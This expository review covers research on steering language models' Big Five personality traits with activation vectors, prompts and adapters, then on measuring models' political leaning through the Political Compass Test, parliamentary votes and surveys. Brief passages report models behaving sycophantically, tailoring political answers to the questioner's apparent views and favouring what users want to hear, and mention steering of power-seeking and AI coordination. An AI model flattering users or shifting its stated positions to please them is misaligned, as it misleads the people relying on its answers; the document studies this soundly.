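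Using the prompt and the vector together worked better than using either alone in all 13 models in the table. Φ was 5.6% to 21.9% higher than with the prompt alone and 3.3% to 26.7% higher than with the vector alone. The largest gain over the vector was in Gemma 3 27B, where the prompt alone had also done much better than the vector alone. Someone who can change both the prompt and the activations therefore has good reason to try the combination first.

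### Why the results differ

Blas and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how earlier work searched for the best steering strength. They argue that it tried too few values, in units that aren't comparable across layers. The useful range does vary enormously between models. In PsySET's emotion tests, it was 3 to 9 for Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma 3 4B. But these figures also show that Banayeeanzade and colleagues adjusted the scale for each model, so they are unlikely to have missed the right range altogether.

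The texts used to build the vectors probably matter more. PsySET's personality data consist of questions about whether the model agrees with a statement, with "Yes" and "No" as the contrasting answers. Blas and colleagues also tried vectors built this way, which did far worse in open-ended answers than vectors built from full statements. The table shows conscientiousness scores for Qwen3-1.7B, the only case for which they report the details, using mean-difference vectors at their best settings.

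| Test and direction | Unsteered | P² | "Yes"/"No" vector | Full-statement vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, up | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Situations, down | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Questionnaire, up | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Questionnaire, down | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

P² was better at raising conscientiousness in the situations than the "Yes"/"No" vector but worse than the full-statement one, so the source of the vector determined whether it outperformed P². These scores come from the classifiers that favour the full-statement vector, but GPT-5.1 later confirmed that vector's overall advantage over P² in this model.

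The table also shows that P² can be weak in a small model. It barely lowered conscientiousness in the situations, and on the questionnaire it lowered the score even when meant to raise it. Blas and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with few-shot prompts, which did slightly better than descriptive ones in PsySET. Their result shows that a good vector can beat one established prompt, but it might not beat a better one.

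Blas and colleagues also tried the vector at every layer and at many strengths and kept the combination with the strongest effect, whereas P² had only one prompt per trait and direction. They apparently chose the combination on the same situations that they used in the final comparison. Some of the chosen settings will have scored highest partly by luck, so a fair test would choose the settings on one set of situations and compare the methods on another.

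Differences in the answers probably contributed as well. Blas and colleagues collected 64-token answers in which the model described its own behaviour at some length. They steered only the reply, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues also steered the prompt. The two groups also used different fluency limits and different models as judges. Neither group scored the other's answers, so the judges' effect is unknown.

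Other evidence is mixed. Blas and colleagues cite *PERSONA* (2026) as another case where vectors beat P², but add that nobody can replicate it yet. For now, in short first-person answers, vectors from full statements look at least as strong as a descriptive prompt. The case for vectors is weaker on questionnaires and against the best available prompts.

### Long conversations

Neither comparison shows whether a shift lasts over a long conversation. An answer of 64 tokens is about 50 words long, while a model used as a companion or tutor may exchange thousands of words with a user.

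Personas set by a prompt tend to fade over a conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models with a sarcastic persona became less adversarial over 100 turns, and models with a cold persona became warmer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested reminders in simulated conversations. Repeating the full persona or prompting the model to reflect on it slowed the decline by 22–38%, but even when the full persona was repeated at fixed points, the average persona score fell by half, from 26.3 to 13.2. Instructions about specific behaviour, given only when the persona had drifted too far, slowed the decline by 87%.

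Models also drift without any assigned persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had GPT-5 play the user in conversations with Qwen 3 32B and tracked how far Qwen's activations moved from those of its usual assistant character. They moved most in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. But *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in 17 of 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, and compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably reset it. A change in a steered model's 50th reply could therefore have nothing to do with the vector, so a long test needs an unsteered conversation of the same length and on the same topic for comparison.

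Steering vectors may keep their effect over a long conversation better than prompts do, because activation addition adds the same vector to the activations at every new token, while a system prompt stays at the start as the conversation grows. But the model also continues from its own steered text, so a steering strength that keeps 64 tokens fluent might produce repetition or caricature after 2,000.

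The closest evidence comes from 15-turn conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. A system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score drifted back towards its normal level. Two other methods kept openness low throughout: a trained adapter and activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a direction. This is encouraging for methods that act inside the model, but capping isn't the same as adding a vector. The test also had only 20 conversations per method, covered one trait, and did not set the methods to equal strength.

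### Trained adapters for the same traits

An adapter changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Training leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction ΔW. The model then runs with

W′ = W + s ΔW

where s plays much the same role as α does in activation addition. Setting s to 0.5 halves the correction, and a negative s reverses it.

In 2026, researchers trained ten such adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. A teacher model wrote pairs of replies, one that fitted a description of the trait and one that didn't, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the first. Further training on Llama's own reflections and conversations then reinforced the trait. All ten adapters shifted their trait both on multiple-choice TRAIT questions and in text scored by a judge model, usually with little loss of knowledge or reasoning ability. Reversing an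 adapter also worked in Gemma 3 27B, where a high-neuroticism adapter with a negative s reduced signs of frustration about as well as a low-neuroticism adapter did.

These results contrast with PsySET, where DPO was the weakest method on most tasks. The training texts probably explain part of the difference, since whole replies show a trait in use, unlike a "Yes" or "No". Adapters take much more work to make than a mean-difference vector, which requires no training. Nobody has compared them with plain activation addition on the same Big Five tests, so it is unclear whether the extra work improves steering.

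The adapter experiments included a control adapter, trained with a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. When users wrongly objected to an answer, this adapter still affected how often the model apologised, almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Some of an adapter's apparent effect on a trait may therefore come from the training procedure. Steering studies would benefit from a similar control, which for activation addition means adding a random vector of the same length and checking whether the trait score moves.

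### Steering that varies with the situation

The methods so far apply the same push whatever the user asks. But a person can be talkative with friends and reserved at work, and *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar inside language models. It identified the neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) that became more active under a prompt for a trait than under a prompt for the opposite trait. The pattern for one trait could differ between topics about as much as the patterns for different traits differed.

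Their method, IRIS, edits these neurons and adds no vector to the residual stream:

1. For each of 30 topics, run the model with prompts for high and low levels of the trait, and record how often each neuron is active. Keep the neurons whose rates differ by more than 10 percentage points.
2. For a new question, compare the model's neuron activity with the stored patterns and give each topic a weight according to its similarity.
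3. Increase the activity of the neurons that go with the trait in proportion to these weights, and switch off those that go with its opposite in the most similar topics.

They tested IRIS on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4o as the judge. Each score is the sum over the two directions, as with Φ, so 6 again means no effect and 10 is the maximum. SPBench is their own set of questions, with 90 per trait spread over the 30 topics.

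| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.27 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| Neuron editing that ignores the situation | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| P² | 9.43 | 9.10 |
| Simple prompt | 8.39 | 8.70 |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues' method) | 8.20 | 7.39 |

IRIS scored very close to fine-tuning, but taking the situation into account added only about 0.16 points to the score of ordinary neuron editing. P² did better than IRIS on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The clearest benefit of IRIS was consistency, with a score variance of 0.30 on PersonalityBench, compared with 0.83 for P².

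Activation addition did worst on both tests, well behind P². This doesn't contradict Blas and colleagues, who used 1,000 statements and a much longer search, whereas Turner and colleagues' original method takes its vector from a single pair of short prompts. The result does show how poorly a weak version of the method can perform. *PERSONA* also adapts to the situation, using actual steering vectors. Its system first predicts which traits suit the current point in a conversation, then adjusts the vectors accordingly.

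### A checklist for a claimed shift

Before accepting that a vector has changed a model's personality, a reader can check the following:

- **Open-ended answers:** the trait moves in free text as well as on a questionnaire, and the judge model wasn't trained on the texts behind the vector.
- **Both directions:** the report gives the unsteered score and the change each way. A combined score such as Φ should come with the value that means no effect.
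- **Separate test material:** the researchers chose the layer and strength on different situations from those in the final test.
- **A strong prompt:** the comparison includes few-shot prompts, and the researchers put similar effort into improving the prompt and the vector.
- **A random vector:** adding a random vector of the same length has a clearly smaller effect on the trait.
- **Competing instructions:** the shift survives the system prompts that the model will actually run with, including ones that describe a different character.
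- **Varied situations:** the shift appears across many topics, including ones that played no part in building the vector.
- **Relevant answers:** the steered text still answers the question, which a grammar score can't establish.
- **Realistic length:** the shift lasts as long as the intended conversations do, compared with unsteered conversations of the same length.

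## Steering several traits at once

Making a model play a particular character usually requires changing more than one trait. For a character high in extraversion and low in agreeableness, the obvious method is to add the extraversion vector and subtract the agreeableness vector. The combined effect is often weaker than expected from their separate effects, for two reasons. Vectors for different traits overlap, so each one also changes the other trait. And if the vectors are applied at different layers, the earlier one changes the activations at the later layer, so the second vector acts on activations different from those used to derive it.

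### Overlap in two dimensions

The cosine of two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose again that activations hold only two numbers, with an extraversion vector e = (1, 0) and an agreeableness vector a = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is simply e·a = 0.6. Suppose also that the strength of each trait in the text depends on how far the activation lies along that trait's vector. To orthogonalize the vectors, one subtracts from each the part that lies along the other:

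e⊥ = e − (e·a)a = (0.64, −0.48)

a⊥ = a − (a·e)e = (0, 0.8)

| Added to the activation | Change in extraversion | Change in agreeableness | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | +1 | +0.6 | 1 |
| −a | −0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| e − a | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.89 |
| e⊥ | +0.64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −a⊥ | 0 | −0.64 | 0.8 |
| e⊥ − a⊥ | +0.64 | −0.64 | 1.43 |

Consider a profile with high extraversion and low agreeableness, where the vectors for the two traits, e and a, have a cosine of 0.6. Adding e also makes the model more agreeable, and subtracting a also makes it less extraverted, so each vector cancels 60% of the other's effect. In general, if the cosine is c, each trait moves by 1 − c when the profile pushes the traits in opposite directions and by 1 + c when it pushes them the same way. A profile high in both traits would therefore overshoot, with each trait rising by 1.6 instead of 1.

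After orthogonalization, each vector moves only its own trait, but its effect shrinks by c², or 36%. Multiplying both vectors by 1/0.64 restores the full effect. The total shift then has length 2.24, compared with 1 for a single trait, and large shifts damage text. Removing the overlap may also remove some of the trait's meaning. Friendliness plausibly belongs to both extraversion and agreeableness, so the orthogonalized extraversion vector might produce text that is talkative and assertive but not friendly.

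### How much real trait vectors overlap

Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosines between their five trait vectors. The largest was 0.68, between extraversion and openness, so by the toy calculation a model steered up on one and down on the other would keep only about a third of each effect. The cosine between extraversion and agreeableness was 0.25, so steering those two in opposite directions would keep about three quarters of each effect.

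They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions accounted for 93–96% of the variation among the five vectors in the four models they report, and they conclude that personality occupies a shared space of few dimensions. But five vectors can vary around their average in at most four directions, so three directions would account for 75% even if the vectors were equally long and all at right angles. The vectors do overlap, but the analysis gives little evidence of how many dimensions a model uses for personality as a whole.

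When Bhandari and colleagues removed the overlap between the five trait vectors by forcing them all to be at right angles, steering became much weaker. They then chose to orthogonalize only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, and suggest that the shared parts help the model write coherently. Although they present their method as suitable for combining traits, they steered each trait separately, so their results don't show how well it steers several at once.

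Other sets of vectors also overlap. *PERSONA* derives its vectors from trait instructions and describes them as approximately orthogonal, but it also reports cosines of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". It helps to compute the cosines for any set of vectors being combined.

### Leakage and the two higher-order factors

A cosine describes the vectors, while leakage concerns what happens to the text. At each strength in their test of linearity, Blas and colleagues also scored the four traits they weren't steering. For every pair of traits, they computed the correlation between the two series of scores and averaged it over steering up and steering down. If Mᵢⱼ is this average when trait i is the one being steered, leakage is

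λ = average over i of (average over j ≠ i of |Mᵢⱼ|)

λ was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B, for example. The paper describes λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but λ is based on correlations, which don't measure the size of a movement. If steering raises openness in even steps from 2 to 5 and lowers neuroticism in even steps from 2.0 to 1.9, the correlation is −1, the same as if neuroticism had fallen by a full point. The paper also leaves out series that a straight line fitted badly, which tends to exclude traits that only fluctuated a little. A high λ therefore shows that other traits moved in step with the steered one, possibly by very little. The slope (the change in the other trait divided by the change in the steered one) would be more useful to someone designing a profile.

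Some leakage is to be expected because the Big Five are correlated in people too. Agreeable people tend to be more conscientious and less neurotic than average, and extraverted people tend to be more open. Psychologists including John Digman and Colin DeYoung therefore proposed two higher-order factors, stability and plasticity. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and roughly means keeping one's emotions, relationships and work in order. Plasticity combines extraversion and openness, and roughly means seeking out new people, activities and ideas.

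Blas and colleagues checked whether steering reproduced the four correlations that these factors predict. They counted a pair of traits as a match only if the correlation had the predicted sign whichever of the two traits they steered, and whether they steered it up or down.

| Pair | Predicted correlation | Cosine in Bhandari and colleagues | Models that matched in Blas and colleagues (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
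| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 0.33 | 10 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | negative | −0.55 | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | positive | 0.68 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | negative | −0.41 | 1 |

No model matched on all four pairs, and 46% of the cases matched overall. Random signs would match in only one case in sixteen, so the models partly reproduce the human pattern. Blas and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But stability and plasticity describe differences between people, so they don't predict that making one person more conscientious would also make that person calmer, which is closer to what a steering experiment tests.

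The cosines have the predicted sign for all four pairs, but they don't fit the two factors well either. Openness and neuroticism belong to different factors, yet their cosine (−0.48) is further from zero than that of agreeableness and conscientiousness (0.33), which share a factor. Reversing neuroticism makes all ten cosines between the five traits positive. This may be because every vector partly reflects how likeable or capable the writer sounds.

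### Training each vector on steered activations

Sequential Adaptive Steering, which Hoppe and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, addresses both overlap and the effect of earlier vectors on later layers. Each trait has its own layer, chosen by the Fisher ratio, and its vector comes from a logistic probe:

1. Train a probe for the first trait on ordinary activations, and scale its weights to length 1.
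2. Run the model on the texts for the second trait, adding the first vector at randomly chosen strengths, and record the activations at the second trait's layer.
3. Train the second probe on a mixture of these activations and unsteered ones.
4. Continue in the same way, with all the earlier vectors added at random strengths.

The random strengths are unrelated to whether a text is high or low in the second trait, so to classify well, the probe has to give less weight to the direction in which the first vector shifts the activations.

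In the toy example, suppose the texts high and low in agreeableness differ on average by (0.6, 0.8), and both numbers vary independently with a variance of 1. The best linear classifier has the direction (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with e is 0.6. Adding e at random strengths with a variance of 3 raises the variance of the first number to 4. By the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the best direction becomes (0.6/4, 0.8) = (0.15, 0.8), whose cosine with e is 0.18. As the variance of the strengths increases, this direction approaches a⊥. The method is thus a gradual form of orthogonalization. It also accounts for how the layers in between change the first vector, which subtracting one vector from another can't do.

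A mean-difference vector would gain little from this procedure, because the random shifts move the averages of both groups by about the same amount and hardly change the difference between them. This makes the procedure less appealing, since mean differences over full statements give the best results for single traits.

Hoppe and colleagues tested a profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote a short sentence about itself for each of the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4 scored the sentences from 1 to 5.

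| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Independently trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential method at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential method shifted all three traits substantially in the intended direction, while independently trained vectors barely moved them and nearly tripled perplexity. The choice of layer mattered about as much as the sequential training, since the same method applied at random layers had almost no effect on the traits.

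The baseline of independent vectors was probably at a disadvantage. The sequential method's strengths were tuned to keep the rise in perplexity below 50%, and perplexity rose by 46%. With the independent vectors it rose by 173%, which suggests that their strengths were not tuned to the same limit. A separate plot of trait scores against perplexity is a fairer comparison, and the sequential method still does better. Both methods used probe vectors, so it remains unknown how well a simple sum of mean differences would work. The other baseline, a model trained with DPO, hardly differed from the unsteered model. DPO adapters have shifted Big Five traits in Llama 3.1 8B, so this was a weak baseline.

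Caricatured answers also get higher scores. For the statement about having few artistic interests, one steered answer was a boast about being a diva and the star of the show. That sounds extraverted and perhaps disagreeable, but it doesn't answer the question. Hoppe and colleagues add that the residual stream can take only a limited amount of steering, so the more traits a profile includes, the less strongly each can be steered.

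### Adding and subtracting vectors

The February 2026 paper *PERSONA* leaves the overlap in place and argues that its effects are small and predictable. It uses ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, and adds or subtracts them at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers from 0 to 100.

One experiment used "nervous" and "careless", whose vectors have a cosine of 0.60. Adding the nervous vector with α = 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. Carelessness therefore rose 18% as much as nervousness, much less than the cosine would suggest. When the researchers added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together, each with α = 1, the resulting scores closely matched those from each vector alone. Carelessness rose to 11.2, exactly the sum of the two separate effects. But this was an easy case because the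 inventive and nervous vectors hardly overlap.

Another experiment covers high extraversion combined with low agreeableness. The researchers kept the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector.

| Outgoing vector (α) | Compassionate vector (α) | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

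*PERSONA* treats this as causal evidence that the traits are independent, because extraversion changed by less than two points. But the model in the first row is still very agreeable. Without the outgoing vector, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered agreeableness by 19.0 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector added, the same subtraction lowered it by only 5.7 points. The two effects are not additive here. The outgoing vector cancelled most of the intended drop in agreeableness, which the extraversion column doesn't show.

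The comparisons with other methods don't show whether combining vectors works. On PersonalityBench, the paper's vectors scored 9.60, almost the same as supervised fine-tuning and slightly more than P², but that benchmark tests one trait at a time. The researchers tested the system that adapts to the conversation on 800 turns in which a character's mood changes. Before each reply, the system chooses a strength between −2 and 2 for each trait and adds up the corresponding vectors. It beat the unsteered model in 73–91% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the unsteered model replied without first working out which traits suited the moment. A fairer baseline would have given it the result of that step as an instruction in the prompt.

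### Setting traits to a target

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, published in October, combine three changes to plain addition. The first, clipping, finds the range of strengths over which a vector's effect rises steadily and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. The second, parametrized strength, replaces the fixed push with a target. If u is a steering vector of length 1 and t is the desired position along it, the new activation is

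h′ = h + (t − h·u)u

At strength 1, the target t is the average position of the texts that show the trait, and at −1 it is the average position of the texts that show its opposite. Steering does not move an activation that is already at the target.

With overlapping vectors, this creates a new problem, because setting one trait also changes the traits set before it. Suppose an activation of (0, 0) in the toy example should end up at 1 along e and −1 along a. Setting extraversion first and agreeableness second gives (0.04, −1.28), where extraversion is 0.04 instead of 1. The reverse order gives (1, −0.8), where agreeableness is −0.04 instead of −1.

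The third change, orthogonalization, removes this dependence on order. It writes the activation as

h = z₁e + z₂a + rest

and sets z₁ and z₂ directly. Changing z₁ leaves z₂ alone, so the order no longer matters. The name is slightly misleading, because the vectors e and a keep their original directions in the model. Setting z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1 gives (0.4, −0.8), and each trait still moves by only 0.4 in the sense of the first table. The method controls where the activation ends up, but later layers may still respond to the overlap.

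Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, but no Big Five traits. For each multiple-choice question, the trait score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The table gives averages for ten combinations whose vectors overlap strongly (an average cosine of 0.76). Unwanted variation is how much one trait's score changes when the other trait's steering strength changes. Range is how much a trait's score can change when its own steering strength changes.

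| Method | Unwanted variation | Range with the other trait at −1 | Range with the other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Target only | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Target with orthogonalization | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement in range comes from using a target, and orthogonalization adds little except independence from order. In free text, however, targets without orthogonalization produced average ranges of at most 0.2 when GPT-5-mini scored six combinations on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for plain addition and 2.2 and 3.3 for the full method. The full method's advantage over plain addition is also smaller in free text, at about 15–18%. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, the full method did better than addition when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) and worse when it was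 at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

The team also compared their method with MAT-Steer, which trains vectors for several attributes together and learns which tokens to apply them to. They used MAT-Steer's published scores because they couldn't reproduce its data split or adapt its code. On a test of toxic language, the unsteered model scored 48.1% in the MAT-Steer results and 89.0% in theirs, so similar gains can't show which method is better. Comparisons within their own runs in Llama 3.1 8B, where they steered truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, are more informative. On truthfulness, for example, the unsteered model scored 63.0%. Plain addition lowered this to 43.5%, or 54.0% with clipping. Targets raised it to 84.0%, or 78.5% with orthogonalization added.

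### Warm but not sycophantic

The hardest test in the paper was to make a model warm without having it simply tell people what they want to hear, as a model used for therapy should be. Earlier research had found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, so Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate the two traits by steering. The scores measure how often the model favoured the warm or the sycophantic answer to a question with two options.

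| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, target with orthogonalization | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The full method recovered some of the warmth that plain addition lost, but the model was still much colder than without steering. Reducing sycophancy lowers warmth by 35 points, while the warmth vector on its own raises it by only 4.5.

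The texts used to build the warmth vector probably don't explain the whole problem, because the team wrote them to separate the two traits. They made 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm, in which the facts, the advice and the amount of disagreement were meant to stay the same. In the 503 sets where the reply should contradict the user, an automated review found no reply that endorsed the user's mistake. Length was harder to control, and the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in about 80% of the sets.

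Orthogonalization changes how the vectors combine, but it doesn't add examples of the combined traits. When the team plotted the activations of all their texts, the region for "warm and not sycophantic" was almost empty, even after orthogonalization. They think some texts meant to show only one trait show both. A more direct approach would be to write contrast pairs for the whole profile, pairing warm replies that disagree with cold replies that flatter, and take a single mean difference in activations. This gives up separate control of each trait, but it would be a useful baseline for methods that combine vectors, as would a prompt that describes the whole profile.

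## Measuring a model's political leaning

As with personality traits, measuring the effect of political steering requires testing the model before and after. Much of the work so far relies on the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz written for people. Researchers have also had models vote on real motions, bills and referenda, and OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models treat opposing political sides alike. The same model can look left-wing on one of these tests and centrist on another, so a steering result depends partly on the test.

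### The Political Compass Test

The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and 10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

The website keeps its formula secret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. Each answer adds a fixed number of points to one of the two coordinates.

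| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average gap between the two extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Standard deviation of the score under random answers | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

The remaining proposition, about whether a free market requires limits on monopolies, counts toward neither axis. Because so few propositions determine the economic score, a steering vector that reverses three strong answers to them can move a model's economic score by more than three points.

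A model that answers at random scores near (0, 0) on average. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against reading a central score as moderation, and their smallest model scored just as it would have if it had ignored the propositions. Steering makes this problem worse because the vector may damage the model's ability to answer. A shift from (−5, −4) to (−1, −1) could reflect either moderation or such damage.

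Fixed response habits also distort the score. In the website's scoring, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", lands at about (0, 4.4), which looks clearly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancel such habits by averaging over four arrangements of the options and their labels. Rearranging can't cancel a tendency to agree with whatever the proposition says. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 propositions as right-wing and only 20 as left-wing, so a model that agrees with everything moves to the right in their scoring. Because the direction of the distortion depends on the formula, a researcher should check what score the formula gives to uniform agreement and uniform disagreement.

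Steering studies can also gain precision by scoring probabilities instead of the chosen answer. Suppose the four answers to a proposition are worth −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 points, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected score is

0.1(−0.6) + 0.6(−0.2) + 0.2(0.2) + 0.1(0.6) = −0.08

If steering changes the two middle probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the expected score rises to −0.04, although "disagree" is still the most likely answer.

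### Forced choices and free answers

The best-known objection to the test comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, and ten of those studies used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. When they left out that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to choose. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers at all. In 95% of a sample of invalid answers, the model said it couldn't express an opinion.

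They then forced two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to choose an answer, and varied the wording of the opening question. Switching between two wordings with the same meaning moved Mistral from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) and GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

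Finally, they asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance, and had GPT-4 classify the stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. This looks more like a greater readiness to agree in multiple choice than two sets of political views, but a multiple-choice score can still misrepresent what a model writes.

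These models date from 2023, but later work has found similar problems. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that phrasing affects a model's score, while sampling settings hardly do. It also found that fine-tuning a model on politically neutral text shifted its score about as much as fine-tuning it on political text. An arbitrary change to the activations might shift the score too, so political steering also needs a non-political control vector. Debevc and colleagues report that having a model write an answer before choosing an option changes its coordinates systematically, though they had only 12 exactly matched pairs of prompts per model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple choice, which gives comparable numbers, and free text, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

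*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test, arguing that it is practical at a large scale and that other questionnaires give models the same general leaning. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained less than 2%. This supports using the test to compare different models, but it is weaker support for using it to measure steering, because a steered model and its unsteered version may differ much less than two unrelated models do.

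### When the questioner states their politics

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For each of the 500 most partisan survey questions, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. With no information about the questioner, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. When the prompt began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", the share rose to 85–93%. Replacing "progressive Democrat" with "conservative Republican" lowered it to 14–43% and moved five of the six models right of centre on the Political Compass Test.

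That opening sentence is ambiguous, because a model could read it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but argue that it can't explain all of it, since the models named the Democratic answer as the one the questioner wanted in 75% of cases even when the prompt gave no identity. Either way, a vector that changes how readily a model accommodates its user could shift its political score without changing anything specifically political. A leaning produced by steering may also vanish when a user mentions their own views.

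### Votes in parliament and Congress

Legislative records contain thousands of questions that no test designer chose, along with real parties' answers. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They kept only the clauses that state what each motion demands, because the preambles argue for the motion.

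To place the models among the parties, they used expert ratings of each party on an economic left-right scale and a cultural scale from libertarian to traditional. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. The regression results are less clear. Dutch progressive parties score about 1–2 on the cultural scale, but the models scored about 5–6, near its middle. A regression fitted to 15 parties or fewer can easily misplace a model that votes unlike any of them. Most of the models were also small or old.

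Two of the measures would be useful for steering. The first is the model's certainty in its vote:

certainty = max(P_for, P_against) / (P_for + P_against)

If steering lowers the probability of "for" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "against" from 0.1 to 0.4, the model still votes for the motion, but its certainty falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The Entity Bias Index is the change in a model's support when the prompt attributes the same motions to a particular party. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions without a party name and 540 with one, the index is −6%. Support tended to fall most when Chen and colleagues named a right-wing party. A steering vector could change how a model reacts to party names without changing its policy positions.

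Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared models with three groups of Americans. They told each model to act as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and gave it the same decisions or questions as the people in that group. For Congress, they used a standard method that places legislators who often vote alike close together.

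| Comparison group | Material | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes, 42 models | mostly between the parties on the main axis, liberal on civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases, 40 models | left of the moderate conservatives, but agreeing about equally with Democratic and Republican appointees |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions, 41 models | all on the Democratic side, some further left than the average strong Democrat |

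The congressional votes and the survey even ranked the models differently. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative on the votes and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. Party discipline may be part of the reason, because it pulls members of Congress towards two distant blocs. A model that judges each bill separately could score between the two blocs even if its policy views are fairly liberal.

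The averages also hide differences between issues. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

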